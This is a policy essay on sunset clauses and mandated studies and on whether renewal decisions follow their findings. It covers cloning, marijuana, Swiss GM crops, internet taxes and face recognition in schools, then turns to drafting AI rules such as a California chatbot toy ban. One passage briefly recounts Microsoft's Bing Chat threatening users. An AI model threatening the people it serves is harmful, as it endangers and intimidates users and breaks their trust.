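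Inconclusive results can help a trial get extended. The Sénat found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to continue the trial. One speaker in an Assemblée nationale committee argued that the first trial had been too rushed to settle anything, and that France should start earlier next time. Socialist members replied that the results were already known and tried to keep the 2027 expiry date. Both positions are reasonable, but if weak evidence always justifies more time, the people running a trial have little reason to design it well.

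Suppliers can become entrenched too. Wintics now has months of experience with the cameras of three large French operators, and its rivals have none from this trial. SNCF told the Sénat that it regretted not being able to test several products side by side. If the state buys a permanent system, it will have much better evidence about Wintics's software than about any rival's, and Wintics will have a head start even if its product is not the best.

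Supporters of temporary permissions reply that the authorities can tighten the conditions or end the trial. On paper, Utah's office can terminate an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company gains no right to continue, but nobody has used that power. The French and EU permissions are better examples because they did lapse, the French one for almost a year and the EU's in 2026.

It also matters what would have happened without a trial. Before 2023, French cities such as Nice and Marseille had already acquired camera software of this kind on uncertain legal ground, so it was becoming entrenched before Parliament voted. A trial was arguably one way to slow that down. The trial set limits, banned facial recognition and produced the only public figures on how badly the software detects fires. But the committee reported that some local authorities and private bodies were still using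 such software outside the trial, so an expiry date may do little to stop its use unless somebody enforces it.

When legislators have had the chance to revise these permissions, they have mostly loosened them. France widened its trial, and in 2025 Utah narrowed its disclosure duty so that in many situations a business has to reveal that it is using AI only if a customer asks. Utah's new audits are an exception, as is its chatbot law, which placed new duties on an entire industry soon after the first agreement.

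In the worked example, a temporary permission did better than a moratorium unless an attempt to withdraw it was likely to fail. A permission is easiest to withdraw when few people depend on it. Utah could end a pilot with 100 acne patients without much protest. By the third year of an agreement, the pilot might have tens of thousands of patients, enough to detect a rare harm, but many of them might no longer have another convenient way to get a prescription.

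## Whether the renewal follows the findings

A study that is finished on time and has good data can still make no difference if the people who ordered it have already made up their minds.

### A test that outsiders can apply

A renewal decision follows a study if it matches the study's main recommendation, or if the decision-makers publicly explain why they departed from that recommendation. Anyone can check this from public documents without guessing at motives.

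The test has to accept a stated reason because most renewals depend partly on preferences, which no study can settle. But almost any politician can supply a reason. A reason deserves more credit if it addresses the study's findings, and more still if it also includes what would change the decision.

A match between a report's recommendation and what legislators do can be weak evidence that the report influenced them. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that legislators relied on the report, and suppose legislators who rely on a report follow its recommendation 95% of the time. If they would have made the same choice 90% of the time without the report, a match raises the chance that they relied on it from 50% to only 51%. If they would have made that choice only 30% of the time, a match raises it to 76%. A match is therefore informative mainly when the recommendation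 was unpopular or surprising.

### California's cloning ban

In 1997, after Scottish scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, California imposed a five-year ban on reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is genetically identical to another person. The state also set up a 12-member advisory committee, whose report was due on 31 December 2001, a year before the ban ended, according to Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Human Cloning and Stem Cell Research*. Henry Greely, a law professor on the committee, told the US Senate that it delivered the report on 11 January 2002 (*Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely*, 2002), which was eleven days late but with almost a year left before the ban ended.

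California Healthline's *Panel Recommends Legislation Banning Reproductive Cloning But Allowing Therapeutic Cloning* summarises the panel's advice that the state should replace the temporary ban with a permanent one but allow scientists to clone embryos for research under regulation. In September 2002 the governor signed one law that banned reproductive cloning permanently and another that explicitly permitted the research.

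This was a less complete success than it appears, because one of the two laws was under way before the committee reported. Beliefnet's *California Bills Address Human Cloning* (2002) notes that Senator Dede Alpert had already introduced the bill for a permanent ban. The committee had also changed its mind. The San Francisco Chronicle (2001) obtained a draft from that August, which advised extending the moratorium by five to ten years while scientists and ethicists worked on the open questions. If the committee had kept to its draft, Alpert's bill might well have passed anyway, since almost nobody in politics was defending reproductive cloning.

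The match between the committee's advice and the law on research cloning is better evidence that the findings had an influence, because that advice was controversial. The US House of Representatives had voted the previous summer to ban both research and reproductive cloning. The committee probably made it easier for Californian legislators to disagree with Washington, though biotechnology companies and patients' groups also wanted that result.

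The committee also wanted a state agency to oversee cloning. The permanent law set up another advisory committee and required annual reports to the legislature, but the California Code pays for the new committee's work only "to the extent that funds are available".

### Australia's Lockhart review

Australia banned both reproductive and research cloning in 2002, and required an independent review within three years. Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations* records that the review committee, chaired by the former judge John Lockhart, started work in June 2005 and reported on 19 December, the last day allowed. Its main recommendations, out of 54, were to keep the ban on reproductive cloning and to let licensed scientists clone embryos for research, provided the embryos did not develop beyond 14 days.

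John Howard's government was reluctant to change the law, but it allowed members a free vote. Kay Patterson, a senator and former health minister, introduced a bill based on the report. This is the easiest case to check because the Parliament of Australia published a table that lists each recommendation beside the part of the bill that deals with it. The bill passed the Senate in November 2006 by 34 votes to 32, and the House of Representatives in December by 82 to 62.

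There is good reason to think the study made a difference here. Parliament reversed a position it had taken four years earlier by passing a bill drawn from the report, and the bill would have failed if two senators had voted the other way. The bans had no expiry date, so they would have stayed in place unless supporters of research cloning won a new majority. The science had not moved in their favour either. Within weeks of the report, investigators in Seoul found that a researcher who said he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos had faked the results.

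The 2002 laws contained one real sunset clause, and it worked badly. It restricted research to embryos created before 5 April 2002, and it lapsed without a review on 5 April 2005, two months before the government appointed the committee. The provisions with no expiry date got a thorough review and a close vote.

When Parliament amended the laws, it ordered another review, which produced the Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review* (2011). According to a summary of the report, most of its 33 recommendations were to update and clarify the legislation or keep existing requirements, and the committee wanted the basic structure to stay. Parliament did not need to vote to keep that structure.

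### The marijuana commission

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 put marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest category. Scientific American describes the listing as provisional until somebody could assess the science. The act created the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse to do that, with two senators, two members of the House and nine people chosen by President Richard Nixon. According to the mandate printed in its report (1972), the commission had up to $1 million and two years from the date its funding arrived.

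Nixon wanted a particular result from the commission. In a 1971 recording quoted by Scientific American, he said he wanted "a goddamn strong statement on marijuana". The commission's chairman, Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor, sent the first report to the president and Congress on 22 March 1972. The members unanimously agreed that marijuana use was not a serious enough problem to justify prosecuting people for smoking it or possessing it to smoke.

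In its report, *Marihuana, A Signal of Misunderstanding*, the commission called its plan "partial prohibition". Growing and selling the drug would remain crimes, and police could confiscate it in public places, but possession for personal use would no longer be an offence. The commission rejected full legalisation because it would establish a market in a drug whose long-term effects were uncertain. It also wanted governments to keep their options open as new information came in.

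Two days later Nixon told reporters that he had read the report and it had not changed his mind. He said a criminal justice system could not work if something was half legal and half illegal. That counts as a stated reason, and it addresses the commission's proposal, but Nixon admitted that he had held the view before reading the report. Congress never explained why it did nothing. Sacco (2022) found in *The Evolution of Marijuana as a Controlled Substance* that the federal government implemented none of the first report's recommendations. In its second report, in 1973, the commission asked Congress to set up another commission to review drug policy again, and Congress has not ordered a review that broad since.

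The report had more success in the states than in Washington. HeinOnline's *How the Carter Administration (Almost) Decriminalized Marijuana* (2025) lists nine states that decriminalised marijuana between 1973 and 1977, starting with Oregon. In August 1977 President Jimmy Carter asked Congress to replace federal criminal penalties for possessing up to an ounce with a fine. He cited the commission and added that states such as Oregon and California had not noticed any significant increase in marijuana smoking. The states had produced evidence that a commission working under a national ban could not have collected. Carter's proposal failed after scandals forced out his drug adviser, Peter Bourne, in July 1978.

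Federal law has only recently begun to change. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved approved medicines containing marijuana, and products covered by state medical licences, to the less strict Schedule III and arranged a hearing on moving the rest. By early November the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision, according to *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026). The provisional listing has lasted more than half a century, partly because it had no end date.

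### Switzerland's modified crops

Switzerland did set an end date, but has moved it five times. In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Supporters had argued that the ban would give scientists time to do the missing research, and the government ordered a national research programme the following month. The ban was due to end in November 2010, but according to the Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture*, the programme's final report was not due until the middle of 2012.

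The Swiss government therefore asked parliament to extend the moratorium by three years so that the researchers could finish "without political pressure", according to its *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*. That was a good reason for an extension, though a better timetable would have made the extension unnecessary.

The report came out in August 2012. The researchers had found no sign that the modified crops they studied were more dangerous to health or the environment than ordinary ones. They also expected the crops then available to bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit. Parliament extended the ban again, and has kept doing so:

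| Ban extended to | Main reason or context |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | To let the research programme finish |
| End of 2017 | Part of a wider debate on farm policy |
| End of 2021 | To work out how to protect farming without modified crops and keep a choice for consumers |
| End of 2025 | Continued disagreement over gene editing and over how the two kinds of farming could coexist |
| End of 2030 | To gain time for a law on new plant breeding techniques |

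The extensions have passed by wide margins. The lower house approved the 2021 extension by 144 to 27, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*, and the 2025 extension by 153 to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Swissinfo reported that no one in the upper house voted against the latest extension.

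Extending the ban seems at odds with a finding that the crops were safe, but the government gave reasons. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* explains that the government would draft rules for growing modified crops if consumers became more willing to accept them and farmers showed real interest. In 2016 the government proposed confining such crops to particular areas, but parliament rejected the proposal and extended the ban.

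The government's explanation is better than most because the government gave conditions that would change its position. The explanation also suggests that Switzerland studied the wrong thing. If the renewal depended on what shoppers would buy and whether neighbouring farms could keep their crops apart, proof of safety would not have settled it. The researchers did study economics and coexistence, but most of the public argument for waiting had been about risk.

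The technology also changed. Scientists published the gene-editing method CRISPR in June 2012, two months before the report came out. CRISPR can alter a plant without adding genes from another species, so safety findings about older modified crops are only partly relevant to it. A supporter of the latest extension can fairly say that new crops need a new assessment, and the same argument will be available in 2030 and probably after that.

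### The divided internet tax commission

In October 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on new taxes on internet access and on taxes that singled out online commerce. It gave a 19-member commission 18 months to study how governments should tax the internet. The commission needed a two-thirds majority, or 13 votes, to make formal recommendations.

The commission delivered its report on 12 April 2000, just before the deadline and eighteen months before the ban expired, which was excellent timing compared with the other cases. But InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress* reported that members voted only 10 to 8 to send it. Bangor Daily News' *Leveling e-commerce* counted 11 supporters for the final version, still two short of a two-thirds majority. The commission did reach that majority on a few less divisive subjects, such as privacy.

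The commission's majority wanted to ban taxes on internet access permanently and extend the ban on discriminatory taxes for five years. Members split mainly over sales tax. States wanted online retailers to collect it even in states where the retailers had no shops or offices, because local shops had to. The commission included state and local politicians who depended on that revenue and executives whose companies would have had to collect the tax. Lebrun (2000) told Congress that a better-balanced commission might have reached agreement. That may be too hopeful, because adding members from either side would have changed who won the vote but not what the states and companies wanted.

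House Speaker Dennis Hastert promised a five-year extension when the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce released its report. The following month, InternetNews' *Net Tax Moratorium Clears Legislative Hurdle* reported that a House committee had approved a bill containing two of the commission's proposals. The House passed an extension, but the Senate did not, and the ban lapsed in October 2001. Congress restored it that November for two years. It lapsed again in November 2003 for about thirteen months. Congress then renewed it several more times and made it permanent in February 2016 in a customs and trade bill.

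So Congress eventually did what the majority had recommended on access taxes, sixteen years later. The report probably deserves little of the credit. The ban was popular with internet companies and their customers, and party leaders already supported it. Other business also seems to have mattered more than the report, since senators who wanted to tax online sales dropped their objections in 2016 after the majority leader promised a separate vote on those taxes. Congress never settled the sales tax dispute, which was the hardest part of the commission's job. The Supreme Court largely settled it in 2018, when it let states require out-of-state sellers to collect the tax.

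*SHOULD INTERNET SALES BE TAXED?*, which appears to be by a member of the commission, says that commissioners can criticize anybody but can't make them listen, and that the commission had already served its real purpose by giving politicians an excuse for delay. This is one disgruntled view, but the commission did let Congress postpone the sales tax question in 1998 without choosing between the states and the retailers.

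### Face recognition in New York's schools

New York's pause on biometric systems in schools is the completed case most similar to the AI laws of 2026. Biometric systems identify people by physical features such as faces or fingerprints. The Lockport school district had installed a security system that used 300 cameras to compare faces with a list of people barred from its buildings. In December 2020 the state banned nearly all biometric systems in schools and ordered a report from its Office of Information Technology Services.

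The New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools* sets out a ban that would last until July 2022 or until the education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorise it before a required report appeared, so a late report would keep the ban in force. The law required public hearings and listed twelve subjects for the report to cover, including privacy, accuracy for different groups and effectiveness, but it set no deadline. The report came out on 7 August 2023, thirteen months after the ban could first have ended.

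The commissioner, Betty Rosa, acted on the mandated study within 51 days. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) prohibited face recognition in every school until a commissioner issued a new order. Schools could decide whether to use fingerprint scanners and other biometric systems after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

Whether Rosa's order matches the report depends on how one reads the report's cautious wording. According to Foss (2023), in *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*, the report found that the risks of face recognition in schools "may" outweigh the benefits, but also that safety concerns could justify using it on visitors. Campus Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools* quotes a passage about "likely lower risks for administrative uses". Biometric Update's *Facial recognition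 shut out of New York State schools* called the report "equivocating". The report did not recommend a ban, as the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, complained in *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023). Rosa's order was stricter than the report because it made no exception for visitors or office work.

The order still passes the test because its reason addresses the evidence. Rosa wrote that the claimed benefits did not outweigh the concerns, since there was little information about real incidents in which the technology had detected and helped prevent violence. One official who has to issue a written order can give such a reason more easily than a legislature, whose members may vote the same way for different reasons.

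The reasoning has two weaknesses. First, the state had banned the systems that might have produced this information. Lockport's system ran for only a few months before the pandemic. The Security Industry Association says it flagged several people who were barred from school grounds, including sex offenders, but that doesn't show whether any of them would have harmed anyone. Second, Rosa treated missing evidence inconsistently. Rosa acknowledged in the order that the concerns about rarely used methods, such as iris and voice recognition, were unknown, but schools may use those methods. Face recognition stays banned partly because its benefits are unknown.

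The difference has plausible grounds. A camera can scan a child's face without the child or a parent knowing, and the order cites studies suggesting that the software misidentifies children and people of color more often. An industry representative told Foss that this was "mostly a solved problem" in newer products. The state could have tested that claim in a laboratory during the ban, without putting a camera in a school.

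The rule still depends on the commissioner, who could replace it at any time. A bill restricting biometrics in schools passed the state Senate on 1 June 2026 and went to an Assembly committee, according to LegiScan's *NY S09643*. The bill would write the commissioner's ban into law and expand it, according to NYCLU's *Biometrics in Schools Ban*.

### Sixteen decisions compared

This table covers the cases in which a dated study can be compared with a decision or a lapse. A power that came up for renewal more than once can appear twice.

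| Case | Study due | Delivered | Expiry | Producer | Main finding or advice | Decision | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US marijuana listing | Two years after funding | Mar 1972 | None | National commission | Stop prosecuting personal possession | No federal change | No |
| US internet taxes | Apr 2000 | Apr 2000 | Oct 2001 | Divided commission | Majority: permanent ban on access taxes | Short renewals, permanent in 2016 | Partly |
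| California cloning | Dec 2001 | Jan 2002 | Dec 2002 | Advisory committee | Ban reproductive cloning, allow research | Both adopted | Yes |
| Australian cloning | Dec 2005 | Dec 2005 | None for the main bans | Independent committee | Keep reproductive ban, allow research | Both adopted | Yes |
| Swiss crops | Mid-2012 | Aug 2012 | Nov 2013 | Research programme | No added danger found | Ban extended, now to 2030 | No |
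| UK methoxetamine | Before Apr 2013 | Oct 2012 | Apr 2013 | Expert council | Ban permanently | Banned | Yes |
| US phone records | None | Jan 2014 | June 2015 | Privacy board | End bulk collection | Ended | Yes |
| UK surveillance | May 2015 | June 2015 | Dec 2016 | Appointed reviewer | One clear law, judges to approve warrants | Mostly adopted | Partly |
| New York fracking | None | 2015 | None | State agency | Serious risks | Banned | Yes |
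| US fentanyl class | Feb 2021 | Apr 2021 | May 2021 | Congress's auditors | Too little data to judge the ban | Extended, permanent in 2025 | Nothing clear to follow |
| New York schools | None | Aug 2023 | July 2022 or later | State technology office | Risks of face recognition may outweigh benefits | Face recognition banned | Partly |
| Section 702, 2024 | None | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023, then Apr 2024 | Privacy board | Court approval for searches about Americans | Renewed without it | No |
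| EU message scanning | Aug 2023 | Dec 2023 | Aug 2024 | European Commission | Too little data to conclude | Extended | Nothing clear to follow |
| New York Bitcoin mining | Nov 2023 | Draft only, May 2025 | Nov 2024 | State agency | None before expiry | Ban lapsed | Nothing clear to follow |
| French cameras | Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 | Mar 2025 | Evaluation committee | No general judgement possible | Lapsed, then revived to 2030 | Nothing clear to follow |
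| Section 702, 2026 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026, then June 2026 | Inspector general | FBI's searches much improved | Lapsed | No |

Five decisions match the findings, three partly match and four don't. In the remaining four, legislators had nothing clear to follow. I chose these cases because detailed records of them exist, and controversial laws leave more records than routine ones, so the counts don't show that a third of all mandated studies succeed. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, the inspector general who audited the FBI did not advise Congress on whether to renew Section 702, so calling the lapse a mismatch assumes that a favourable audit was an argument for renewal.

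### Why decisions depart from findings

Disagreement about values best explains the Swiss and marijuana cases. Nixon objected to tolerating the use of a drug that it was illegal to sell, and more research on its health effects would not have answered that objection. Swiss legislators mostly didn't dispute the safety findings, but they gave more weight to consumers' dislike of modified food and to the reputation of Swiss farming. Better studies of either subject would probably have made little difference to the vote.

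Values can't be the whole explanation, though, because people disagreed about cloning at least as deeply. Australian members who thought it wrong to create an embryo and destroy it voted against Patterson's bill whatever the Lockhart committee had found. The bill passed because enough members were in the middle and the free vote released them from party discipline. A study can matter a great deal when the votes are that close, but to change the 2025 result in the Swiss lower house, a study would have had to persuade more than fifty members.

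Bargaining over other subjects explains more of the American cases. Congress tied internet access taxes first to a dispute about sales taxes and finally to a customs bill. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 because Democrats objected to the president's choice of intelligence chief. An expiry date encourages such bargaining, because anyone whose vote is needed to renew the law can ask for something in return. The marijuana listing had no expiry date, so its opponents lacked this leverage.

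The default, meaning what happens if legislators don't act, explains only some of these outcomes. It fits the marijuana case, where Congress could reject the commission's advice by doing nothing, and New York's mining ban, which ended because nobody renewed it. But Australia's Parliament changed the ban on research cloning, which would otherwise have continued, and Switzerland's parliament has voted five times to keep the ban there, which would otherwise have ended. The default probably decides the outcome when legislators are evenly divided or busy with something else, but a large majority that cares about the result can usually overcome it.

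Weak findings are the most common problem in the table and the easiest to overlook, because nobody has visibly ignored anything. Of the four rules without a clear study to follow, three eventually got more time, although France's trial first lapsed for almost a year. The fourth, the mining ban, expired before its study existed. After a weak report, an extension is tempting because it spares both sides a final decision. New York's school report was slightly firmer, but its wording was only "may outweigh", so the commissioner still had to make the judgement that the legislature had hoped the report would help with.

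Better data could help with the fentanyl ban or the French cameras, where the evaluators said they could not reach a conclusion. It would have done little for the marijuana commission, whose members unanimously reached a conclusion that the president had already rejected.

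## How to write an AI clause that yields usable evidence

Data about AI may go out of date quickly, because the system that researchers test may no longer be on sale when their report comes out. New York's governor signed the law ordering a study of Bitcoin mines in November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft appeared in May 2025. Bitcoin mines worked in much the same way on both dates, but a study of chatbots on that timetable would have started with a program that could only exchange text and finished when its successors could search the web, interpret pictures and write working software.

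### How fast AI evidence ages

Suppose a legislature had ordered a two-year study in February 2025, and the researchers had started by testing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that month. In July, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the service that other companies use to build products on its models, so the researchers could no longer have repeated their tests there. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-6 Astra followed in 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra that November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The study would still have had about three months to run.

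If each of those five releases had a 10% chance of overturning a finding, the finding would survive all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 10% is invented. At that rate, if legislators ignored an overturned finding, the ageing of the evidence would be enough on its own to push the two-year moratorium in the worked example under its 62.5% threshold.

Some findings age even faster. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that earlier models had solved 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain too hard for AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25%. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94% by September 2026.

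Other findings should last much longer. These are rough judgements:

| Finding | How long it is likely to last | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| How often one model gives dangerous answers | Until the next update | Any change to the model or its filters |
| Whether a particular filter works | Months | Users finding ways around it |
| A method for testing toys | Years | Developers training their models on the test questions |
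| A system for reporting incidents | Years | A change in what counts as an incident |
| How a year with a chatbot toy affects children's sleep, play or speech | Years | Toys that hold children's attention much better |

A legislature gets more from paying for a reusable test than for a single result. Once researchers have written 30,000 simulated conversations, they can run them again on each new model, probably within days. They would have to keep some of the conversations secret and add harder ones as models improve.

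Evidence about children stays useful longer than evidence about software because children change more slowly, but it still depends on the toy studied. If a study in 2028 found no effect from a clumsy talking bear, that result would be weak evidence about the effects of a bear that a child prefers to their friends.

### How much evidence should AI rules wait for?

One response is to wait for firmer evidence before regulating. Governor Newsom took roughly that view in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, arguing that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that year that "highly committal" rules should require a high standard of evidence of risk.

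Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that missing evidence is a reason to pass some rules now. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but think it makes process rules more urgent, because those rules produce the missing information.

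Their main reason is that the evidence won't appear on its own. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Nine flights without a disaster rule out only a failure rate above about 28%, by the method used earlier for drug trials.

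Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret helping the company do this: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since Australia's Parliament asked for a study of cloning and then acted on it, but demands for more proof do tend to come from those who want delay.

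The two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. By 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors wanted governments to make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harms after release, and to protect good-faith outside researchers from lawsuits and account bans. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends rules that generate evidence. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Readers should know that, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

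The two sides still disagree about how much proof a substantive rule needs, and neither gives a number. Casper and colleagues understate the burden of process rules when they call the downside of registering large AI systems with a government practically negligible. Registration for Schedule I drug research is also a process rule, and it drove junior scientists to study something else.

California's toy ban looks odd by either side's standards because it is a substantive rule, the kind that needs more evidence, and it came without the process rules that both sides would support.

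In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends sunset clauses to keep outdated rules from lingering. US law, for example, requires truck drivers to put out warning triangles when they stop, which makes little sense for a truck with no driver. Frazier concedes that legislators often promise a review to win votes and then don't hold a good one. A vague clause also leaves firms guessing whether the law will last. To address these problems, Frazier proposes setting the criteria in advance and having university law centres evaluate the law.

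Frazier also recommends sunrise clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator can enforce it. Frazier's cautionary example is California's privacy agency, which fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules. The same idea would work for a study. If the time limit on a ban started only once the researchers had money and staff, a slow start would not reduce the time for research. But officials could then extend the ban by not hiring anyone.

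Frazier's statistics on regulatory reviews may overstate how often rules fail. In one study, 22 US agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time when they reviewed rules, and Frazier infers that legislators probably get many statutes wrong too. But agencies may review the rules they already want to change, and clarifying a sentence is not evidence that the rule failed.

### What each drafting choice costs

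**The clause should name a question that a study can answer by the deadline.** For example, it could ask whether chatbot toys double the share of children with sleep problems over a year, rather than whether they are safe. Such a clause is harder to pass than a vague one, because legislators have to agree beforehand on what would change their minds. Kolt and colleagues looked at four prominent AI frameworks, from the US, China and the EU, and found that all of them had ways to adapt but none specified what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can anticipate every contingency. A clause can allow for that by fixing one question and letting the researchers report anything else they find.

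New York ordered its mining study without providing money for it. An appropriation in the act fixes that, but it also makes a budget fight more likely. In California, expensive bills go to a "suspense file", where many die without debate. The final toy ban needed no fiscal review, but the Senate Appropriations Committee examined an earlier version in April 2026. The main cost it found was extra work for the courts, and a study would have added a definite sum.

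**Compelled company data.** A state has little leverage over companies that a ban keeps out of its market. California could require any company that wants to sell chatbot toys there after the ban to supply records from toys sold elsewhere. Some companies would refuse, probably those whose records look worst. The existing reports on companion chatbots can't substitute for these records. According to an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, they can't include identifiers or personal information about users, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from using them to follow the same child over time.

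**A research exemption** is easy to write, but it exposes some children to a product the state considers dangerous. It also creates a loophole, since a company could sell toys to thousands of families and call it research. Capping the number of families and banning companies from charging them would close most of that loophole. Requiring a permit for each project would close more of it but, judging by the drug laws, would also deter many researchers.

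**Interim reports** give legislators something to use if the final report is late, but they also tempt people to claim success too early. If researchers check a trial five times as the data come in, using the usual 5% significance test each time, their chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises to about 14%. It is safer for interim reports to give the toys' test results than to draw conclusions about how the toys affect children.

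Congress set up something close to a guaranteed vote on closing military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission's list of closures took effect unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days, which it never did. The process produced decisions, but legislators gave up the power to amend the list. A state legislature also can't firmly commit its successors to a vote, because they can change their own procedures.

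### Conditional sunsets, and whether they win votes

A conditional sunset makes a law's expiry depend on whether an evaluation is delivered or what it finds. Underhill and Ayres describe two versions. In the first, the law lapses if the evaluation doesn't find it effective, but legislators must still vote to renew it if it does. In the second, a favourable evaluation keeps the law in force automatically. The difference matters because legislators often do nothing. Underhill and Ayres say conditional sunsets are not yet widely used.

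"Effective" is a poor condition for a ban, because a ban on chatbot toys is effective if the toys disappear from the shops, whether or not they were harmful. The condition has to refer to the toys' safety. It should also refer to a recent test, because a safety certificate from 2028 would be weak evidence about the models of 2031.

When a ban expires only after an evaluation is finished, the agency running the evaluation can influence how long the ban lasts. It can hurry the report if it dislikes the ban or delay it if it likes the ban. A conditional sunset therefore still needs a final date.

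Legislators might accept these complications if a conditional sunset made a bill easier to pass. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009 and found that 13% of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the time limits account for a good part of the difference. But spending programmes that Congress routinely renews tend to have end dates, so it is hard to be sure that the model separated the effect of a time limit from the effect of being a routine renewal.

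Underhill and Ayres avoided that problem by running an experiment. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and paid them three dollars each. Each person read about one proposed health law and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- The topic was either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.
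- The law was liberal, neutral or conservative. For overdoses, for example, it legalised supervised injection sites, trained people who respond to overdoses, or increased penalties for drug possession.
- The law had no expiry date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

Each of the 18 versions had about 90 readers. Neither kind of sunset significantly changed support overall. Both kinds raised support for conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but neither raised conservatives' support for liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side compromised.

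The asymmetry is the less reliable result because it was only marginally significant in the basic analysis, the researchers did not correct for running many tests, and both topics were goals that liberals tended to care about more. The participants were also members of the public, not legislators, who trade votes as part of their job.

Every version of the law in the experiment included a study of whether the law worked. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding an expiry date to a law that already has a study, and the date changed support little. The experiment can't show whether adding a study to a law like California's would win or lose support. The conditional sunset drew about as much support as the ordinary one, so there is no sign that drafters would lose support by choosing it.

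### Rolling reviews without an expiry date

The EU's AI Act has no expiry dates and relies on repeated reviews instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applications. It must also report on broader questions by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

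This should suit a technology that changes quickly, since a new report is due each year and the protections stay in place if one is late. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for the first report. It appeared on 20 May 2026 as the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

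By then lawmakers had already made the main decisions. The Commission had proposed changes to the act in November 2025, and the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the political agreement on them to 7 May, thirteen days before the review came out. The changes became law in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

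The lateness probably did less harm than those dates suggest, because the report's most useful finding had already become public in a letter. Bertuzzi reported in March that the Commission had written to a member of the European Parliament that the act's bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers and governments were already pushing for an explicit ban, and the July amendments added two new prohibitions.

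The rest of the evidence was thin. The Commission looked at 3,791 incidents from an automatically compiled database of mostly news stories, and the data ended on 31 May 2025, almost a year before publication. Nearly half the incidents fell outside the act or under other EU laws. Member states said they had little concrete data that could justify a revision. The Commission decided to monitor developments and collect more evidence on AI companions and mental health chatbots, the products most like California's toys.

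It could hardly have done much better so soon, because the rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply. The July amendments delayed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The broader report is due in August 2028, so the Commission will have eight months of experience with them instead of two years.

Another weakness is the review's limited independence. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Office, which enforces part of the act, is within the Commission and not legally independent. The same office developed the review's method. This is a slightly less serious problem than the FBI counting its own violations, but nobody outside the Commission has to check the work.

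Rolling reviews seem to keep up with technology better than a sunset clause does, but they seem less effective at forcing a decision. A sunset clause can require the same yearly testing and still set a date for the decision.

### California's toy ban, redrafted

What follows is an illustration. Nobody has proposed this text, and a lawyer would need to fix it. The ban on GovBuddy ends on 1 January 2031, so the timetable counts back from there:

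| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2031 | A new law takes effect, or the default does |
| 31 August 2030 | Last day for legislators to pass a bill |
| February 2030 | Usual deadline for introducing bills |
| 1 December 2029 | Final report |
| 1 August 2029 | Draft report, followed by 60 days of public comment |
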